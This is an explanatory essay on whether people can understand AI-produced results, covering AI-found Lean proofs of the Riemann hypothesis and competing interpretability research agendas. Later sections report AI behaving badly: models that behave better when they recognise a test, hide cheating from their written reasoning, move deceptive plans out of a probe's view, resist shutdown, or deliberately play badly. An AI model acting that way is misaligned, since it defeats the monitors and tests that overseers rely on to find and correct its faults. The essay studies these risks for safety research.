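An explanation is checkable if someone can confirm that it is correct without trusting whoever produced it. It is usable if it lets someone correctly answer new questions, such as what would happen if a part failed. It is graspable if a person can hold its main ideas in mind, see why they lead to the result and explain them to someone else. Programs can check and use explanations, but grasping one, as defined here, requires a person.

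The explanation of the three-neuron network that finds a maximum has all three qualities. These qualities have usually occurred together in mathematics too. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which tell people why a theorem is true. Until recently, nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it, but AI systems now can.

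People can also grasp an argument without being able to check it. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of William Thurston's theorem about a class of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston had a major insight but published incomplete proofs, and critics said this held the field back.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number *s* except 1. The hypothesis is that wherever ζ(s) is zero, *s* is either a negative even number or has real part ½. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

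The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

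1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement, and not one that merely looks like it. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

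Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on) that the results depend on and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version about 220 times shorter, with 76,000 lines, and it passed every check too. They also posted a "readable" edition, which is longer than that version, at 300,000 lines.

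So the proof can be checked to a higher standard than almost any that people have written. People can also use its result. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number *n* is prime, but the test was certain to be right only if a more general form of the hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, it is enough to repeat the test for every base up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's proof covers the more general form, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof.

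Using the proof itself is harder, but Sernau and colleagues did so when they rewrote it with Claude's help. Lean can also determine some facts about the proof exactly, such as the full list of axioms it depends on, which contains only the three standard ones. Somebody reading thousands of pages could never be as sure that the proof made no extra assumption.

### What mathematicians have learned from it

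So far, mathematicians have learned that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true and roughly which mathematics the proof uses. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people have digested them, and puts this proof last. After a very early look, he wrote that it seemed to need the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with other fields. Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

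The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years. All these remarks date from the first few days, so they are weak evidence of how much people will eventually learn.

Rubinstein has made a start with a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the last part of the argument, but has to rely on the Lean code for much of what comes before. The guide is a working draft, and grew by 101 pages between its first version on 21 November and its second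 a day later.

On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same general hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Although Masullo wrote for human readers, this was not enough to establish whether the argument worked.

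It matters that people understand a proof, because they often value a problem more for the methods it leads to than for the answer. Terence Tao (2026) made this point about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Knowing whether solutions to the equations can break down would make little difference to weather forecasting, since engineers already know from experience how well their simulations work. Tao feared that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

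Mathematicians can reasonably claim to understand a proof collectively even if none of them grasps all of it. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors, but each part made sense to somebody. The Lean proof doesn't yet meet even this standard. Alpöge guided the search but released the result before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

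### Teaching people what a network knows

Physicists may soon face the same situation. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review excerpt of Grace Huckins's book in which his remarks appear. Krenn still thinks that tools, possibly including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

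A chess experiment suggests that people can learn some of what a stronger machine has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in the AlphaZero network. Each concept was a direction in the network's activations that helped to account for a sequence of its moves. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that seemed to contain something missing from human games.

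Four grandmasters then took part in three phases. They first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

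| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it to the same square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of that weakness. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player had found none of AlphaZero's moves on earlier puzzles for this concept, but found two of four on new ones.

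All four players improved, but the smallest gain was one puzzle. Schut and colleagues concede that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so easier puzzles or simple practice could explain part of the gain. One player solved a puzzle in the first phase and then missed a later one based on the same concept. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

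It is also unclear how well the players understood the concepts. They learned from examples, as chess students often do, and might have picked up a skill they couldn't fully put into words. According to Newsroom America, their comments suggest some explicit understanding, but it is hard to judge how complete it was. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would want to explain their methods to one another. The concepts were also about chess, so a grandmaster who mastered every concept in AlphaZero would play better but still couldn't say how its weights produce a move.

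### An explanation for an algorithm to use

The Alignment Research Center is prepared to do without explanations of large networks that people can grasp. It describes its hand analysis of small networks as mainly a warm-up, and it wants an algorithm that produces mechanistic estimates for networks of any size. It calls this approach "ambitious" because the algorithm should exploit all the structure in a network to estimate any quantity of interest, and "mechanistic" because the algorithm derives its estimates from that structure. But it says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word.

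Suppose developers want to know how likely a model is to help someone release a virus. The algorithm would take the model's weights and an explanation of them, perhaps trillions of numbers long, and return that probability. Because no person would have to read the explanation, the center's plan doesn't depend on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, although it does depend on other conjectures.

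Few people would say that such an algorithm understands the network, any more than a weather simulation understands storms. If a conversational AI used the same explanation to answer every question about the network, including what would happen if the network were different, it would be more natural to say that the AI understood the network, though the people asking would still know only its answers.

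### Where the trust goes

The main objection to relying on a machine's explanation is that people have to trust the machine instead of the network. If the machine is itself a large network, it needs explaining too. It could make the same mistakes as the network it studies, or training could have taught it to give answers that people like.

Even if the explanation is correct, the version people read may not match it. OpenAI released a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, together with a Lean proof. In October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond, according to Torres. Anyone who studied the written proof was therefore not studying the argument the computer had checked. An AI system's short summary of a huge explanation could also fail to match the explanation.

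The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying primes in order means testing 24 primes, up to 89, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody had to trust Claude to accept the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

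They did have to trust the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. People now have to trust only a statement that experts can read and a few fairly small programs, which is far less than 17 million lines.

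This is a convincing reply for mathematics, but only part of it carries over to neural networks. Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean is useful because the hypothesis has an exact statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, including whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Nobody has an exact statement of "this model will not deceive its users" to test in this way.

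A mechanistic estimate isn't a proof, so no program can check it the way Lean checks proofs. Researchers can compare an estimate of an event's probability with random sampling when the event is common enough, but not when its probability is one in 10¹⁸. For such rare events, they would have to test the estimation algorithm on common events and assume that it also works for rare ones. That assumption is safer if the algorithm is a fixed procedure that people understand than if it is another trained network.

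People also have to choose what to ask. If the developers of the model in Hilton's example ask how likely it is to cause harm on prompts dated 2026, the algorithm could give exactly the right answer and they would still know nothing about the branch for 2032.

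## What each position asks researchers to do

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows how much work it would take to find a full explanation of a large network, or whether people could rely on a machine that held one. Their choices depend as much on their beliefs about the future of AI as on their beliefs about networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now uses whatever partial understanding helps with a particular safety problem. Gao wants the field to keep working towards full understanding. The Alignment Research Center hopes to train safer models using explanations that no person would read.

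### Starting from a safety problem

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team gives several reasons for abandoning near-complete reverse engineering. Features can extend across several layers. Models now write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use software tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. The team also cites self-repair, autoencoder errors that show "no signs of going away", and the cost of networks trained to be readable.

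The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Researchers have had success explaining the legible structure but have made little progress on the rest. The team can't rule out that more time and investment would change this, but it is willing to leave the messy part unexplained. If the team is right, partial explanations should work well for typical behaviour and badly for exceptions.

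The team's alternative is to work backwards from a problem. One of its examples goes like this:

1. Developers will need to find out how well aligned future models are.
2. They therefore need models that act the same way whether or not someone is testing them. The team calls an intermediate goal of this kind a North Star.
3. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current one. They take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to suppress the recognition.
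4. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They invent something new only if these fail.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which used a simple steering vector. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had made progress on the North Star. A lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

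Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team suggests a time limit, ideally about two weeks. Researchers should then look for a task on which their insight makes a difference, and move on if they can't find one. The task can be as simple as testing a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful ones.

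The team wants people to judge ambitious research in the same way, by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely it reproduces a model's activations. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that this rewards whatever improves the metric. Looking inside a model takes more work than prompting it, yet both are judged by the same score, so a project that teaches researchers something about the model but scores lower than a prompt will be abandoned. This is a reasonable worry about incentives. The team's rules do allow for understanding, since a successful prediction counts as a task, but researchers can make a correct prediction about refusal while understanding only a small part of the mechanism.

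The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five. It would keep much of its approach even if such AI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can test.

### Understanding as a debugger

Gao replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view that OpenAI's interpretability team does not necessarily share. Gao compares pragmatic methods to looking for a fault in a program by printing a few values on each run, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. Each run yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, which often exposes mistaken assumptions that nobody had thought to check. Gao expects mechanistic understanding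 to help most where different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming.

Gao also argues that very capable AI will probably look quite different from today's models. Researchers who know why a method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

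An example from Nanda's 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin supports this, although Nanda was using it to make a different point. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to change what the model believed, because when asked how to get to the tower, it gave train directions to Rome. But Nanda compares the edit to adding loud new records to a database without deleting the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". A single prompt can expose this fault, but somebody has to think of it, and a person who knew how the edit worked would have had a reason to try it.

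Gao wants researchers to start with small models and work up to large ones. Weight-sparse models take too much compute to scale up, but Gao thinks that improving them could produce a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. By studying it, researchers would learn how to build a readable GPT-2. They might also find patterns that recur within models and use them to reduce the compute their methods need. The Google DeepMind team is wary of this approach because it thinks even the small version of GPT-2 is so different from current models that researchers may spend their time on quirks that don't generalise. It asks for a stronger justification before anyone studies models of that size.

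Gao sees a different problem with incentives from the one yogesh sees. An explanation that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an older one that passed a weaker test, so researchers have little reason to be strict. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more. He grants that full understanding may be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a big risk with a large potential benefit.

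### Training against a prediction

The Alignment Research Center wants to use explanations to change models as well as to understand them. Christiano describes the plan in *Returning to ARC*:

1. Find a mechanistic explanation of how a model behaves during training.
2. Use the explanation to predict how the model will behave in other situations.
3. Build the prediction into the loss, so that training improves behaviour in those situations too.

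Suppose a model gives true answers only when its input suggests that it is in training. It makes no errors in training, and developers can penalise only behaviour they can produce and observe, so ordinary training leaves it as it is. A good explanation of the model's accuracy would include that condition. An estimator that used the explanation might predict that 90 percent of the model's answers would be false after release. Developers could then train the model to lower that number.

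The estimator would never label a model as "trying" to do something. In Christiano's chess example, a model sometimes plays badly on purpose. The estimated chance that it wins should be lower in those games, because whatever makes the model try also affects whether it wins. To detect an attempt to seize power, developers could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. This fails if the model could fool the investigators. Developers could instead estimate what people would find if they first shut down all AI systems, but Christiano calls even this "far from bulletproof".

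One reader of the post objects that the weights can't determine what counts as aligned. The same action can be helpful or negligent depending on what someone wanted and the circumstances, so people still have to decide which differences in a model's computation matter. The center's approach still requires this judgment, but makes it part of the questions, such as what an investigator would consider horribly wrong.

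Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives the center a 10 percent chance of achieving three things in time: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Overall, he estimates that the center's work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He thinks few projects with similar resources would do as much. These estimates are personal judgments, and small changes to them would change the conclusion.

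| | Google DeepMind team | Gao | Alignment Research Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone | Suppress a current model's recognition of tests | A readable GPT-1 | Explain the small networks in *AlgZoo* |
| Measure of progress | Results on a proxy task | Stricter tests of whether an explanation matches the model | Estimates that beat sampling |
| Reason to stop | No useful task after a short exploration | None given | A method whose cost grows faster than that of training |

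Christiano also thinks that if the center's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months. He considers the center's work quite similar to ambitious interpretability that is meant to be strong enough to train against, but thinks the center is more likely to succeed.

### Whether the field has stopped aiming at solutions

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticized the approach to choosing projects in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that planning backwards from impact steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had developed them.

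Ngo also criticized AI safety more broadly, saying that large parts of it are "not even aspiring" to be the kind of work that could solve misalignment. He later clarified that he mainly meant work such as testing for dangerous abilities, forecasting and policy, and that he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled. But he fears it will drift in the same direction. For example, researchers might start out suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested in order to fix the model, and end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

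One commenter replied that nearly all progress is incremental, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning or limiting what an untrusted model can do could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know in advance that it would. The commenter also argued that if the outcome could really go either way, many modest improvements should be able to change it.

Ngo thinks incremental work succeeds only with luck and can also do harm, so he prefers work that is likely to be good in most circumstances. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that seem to him to meet this standard. He puts the probability of doom below 50 percent and does not claim that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. His critic agrees that any approach might backfire but expects the incremental ones to reduce risk substantially overall.

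Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for either side, because we remember the curious people who succeeded and not the ones who found nothing. Members of the Google DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected research the field should do, but they agree that it should do some. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that the field put this aside when it began to scale up deep learning and pursue results that were easier to measure. If he is right, this shift is an example of the displacement that yogesh expects in interpretability.

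### Whether models would learn to hide

Developers who can detect a bad behaviour will want to train it away, but the detector may then stop working. Suppose a probe detects deception by reading the first of two numbers in a model's activations. If training penalises the probe's score, the model can lower it by no longer deceiving, or by representing its deceptive plan with the second number, which later layers can use but the probe doesn't read. Both bring the penalty to zero, so if deception also helps the model earn reward, training will favour hiding the deception. Much the same thing happened in text when the OpenAI model learned to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning.

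A comment on Gao's post argues that this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can ever be. Developers can slow the process by using the detector only to choose among finished models. Picking the best of 16 models applies only four bits of selection, whereas training against the detector adjusts the weights repeatedly. But this selection still favours models that happen to fool the detector.

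Deeper understanding might help in two ways. First, developers who know why a model deceives can correct the cause, such as a task that rewards cheating, and keep the detector out of training. Second, a full explanation has to account for everything important in the model's behaviour. If the model moved its plan to the second number, an explanation that covered only the first would no longer predict that behaviour, and researchers could notice the failure. A probe wouldn't reveal the change in this way because it doesn't have to account for the model's behaviour.

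Another commenter warns that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts. Researchers might then know that their explanation was incomplete but have no efficient way to complete it. The Alignment Research Center's plan has a similar problem because it trains models against an estimate of risk. Unless the explanation is kept up to date as the model changes, training could find weights for which the estimated risk is low but the real risk is high. The center hopes to avoid this by building the explanation alongside the model. So far, only argument supports the claim that it is hard for a model to hide things from a full explanation, since no large model has a full explanation to train against.

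### What the disagreement turns on

The most obvious dispute is over how much time is left before very capable AI arrives. A supporter of ambitious interpretability, commenting on Gao's post, suggests calling a project promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Such a project is of little use to someone who expects very capable AI in two to five years. But a short timeline does not always favour practical work. Christiano wants to do conceptual research now because, if existing methods fail, he expects people to gain only months or years by slowing AI down, and to spend much of that time dealing with emergencies.

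AI may do much of the research, which could compress ten years of work into far less time. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda is pessimistic about what human researchers can achieve, but he makes an exception for large numbers of AI researchers because he finds their effects too hard to predict. One could take this as a reason to leave full understanding to AI researchers. Christiano worries that their conceptual work may be poor even when it looks good, so he wants people to define the problem first. The center is also hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible. Its standard should help with this, because an AI's estimates, at least for common events, are easier to check than a plausible account of a circuit.

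The camps also differ over which insights will carry over to new systems. Gao expects large changes. The Google DeepMind team thinks that if very capable AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Christiano's view is closer to the team's, so his case for theory doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. He thinks a description of future AI he wrote in 2016 fits the AI of 2026 well, and that the remaining changes may be even smaller.

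Some simple methods may not last even without such a change. Reading the model's written reasoning explained Gemini's shutdown resistance, but Nanda told Wiblin that this method was wonderfully convenient but "very fragile". Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for tools that read activations, although such tools need not explain the whole network.

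The deepest disagreement may be about how much assurance people need. According to a common argument, a deceptive AI can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processes, so only interpretability can make us confident that a model is safe. Nanda once accepted this argument. He now thinks that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can meet the standard it implies, perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he recommends combining many imperfect safeguards. Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help. If the misses are independent, such a tool would miss about one concept in five on any occasion. It could be very good at catching bad behaviour that a model repeats, because it would have many chances, but it would be a poor defence against a single decisive act.

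Someone who would accept a large reduction in risk can therefore support the pragmatic programme without believing it will ever explain a network. But anyone who wants to know in advance that a model is safe has to hope that either ambitious interpretability or the Alignment Research Center's work succeeds.

In practice the camps agree on a lot. The Google DeepMind team says that reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. Gao's critic thinks ambitious research is more likely to apply to very different future systems, and suspects that the two hardly disagree about what to do. Christiano likes ambitious interpretability and understands why people choose something more practical. Nanda and Lindsey commented on drafts of Gao's post. The camps differ mostly over where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go, and people can feel strongly about that without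 thinking the other programmes are hopeless.

### What companies and governments have asked for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would check a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would then train the model further to fix the problems and scan it again. If they repeated this cycle often enough, the training might produce a model whose problems the scan misses.

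The goal was more optimistic than Amodei's own forecast. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. A few months later, Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

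Reliably detecting most problems would not require full understanding, so Anthropic could pursue that goal with pragmatic methods, and it increasingly has. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. The statement was part of an update on a wider alignment goal, which the company retired in its current form while it considers which goals would work best. None of the roadmap's remaining dated goals concerns interpretability. Lindsey says the interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

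Interpretability has therefore become a normal part of how Anthropic tests its models, which it was not in early 2025. It is less clear whether interpretability can reliably detect most problems. In October 2026, METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods as a whole would detect a higher risk from misalignment. The company has between a few weeks and about a year left, depending on how one reads "by 2027".

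Amodei asked much less of governments. He thought it was too early to require brain scans of AI, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years might give interpretability time to mature. Some laws already require a narrower kind of explanation. Amodei gave the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must legally be able to explain their decisions. A lender could in principle do this for each applicant without explaining the whole network.

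By November 2026, Amodei was proposing much stronger rules. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. But the five principles he suggests for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Companies and governments could adopt all five without anyone being able to explain how a model works.
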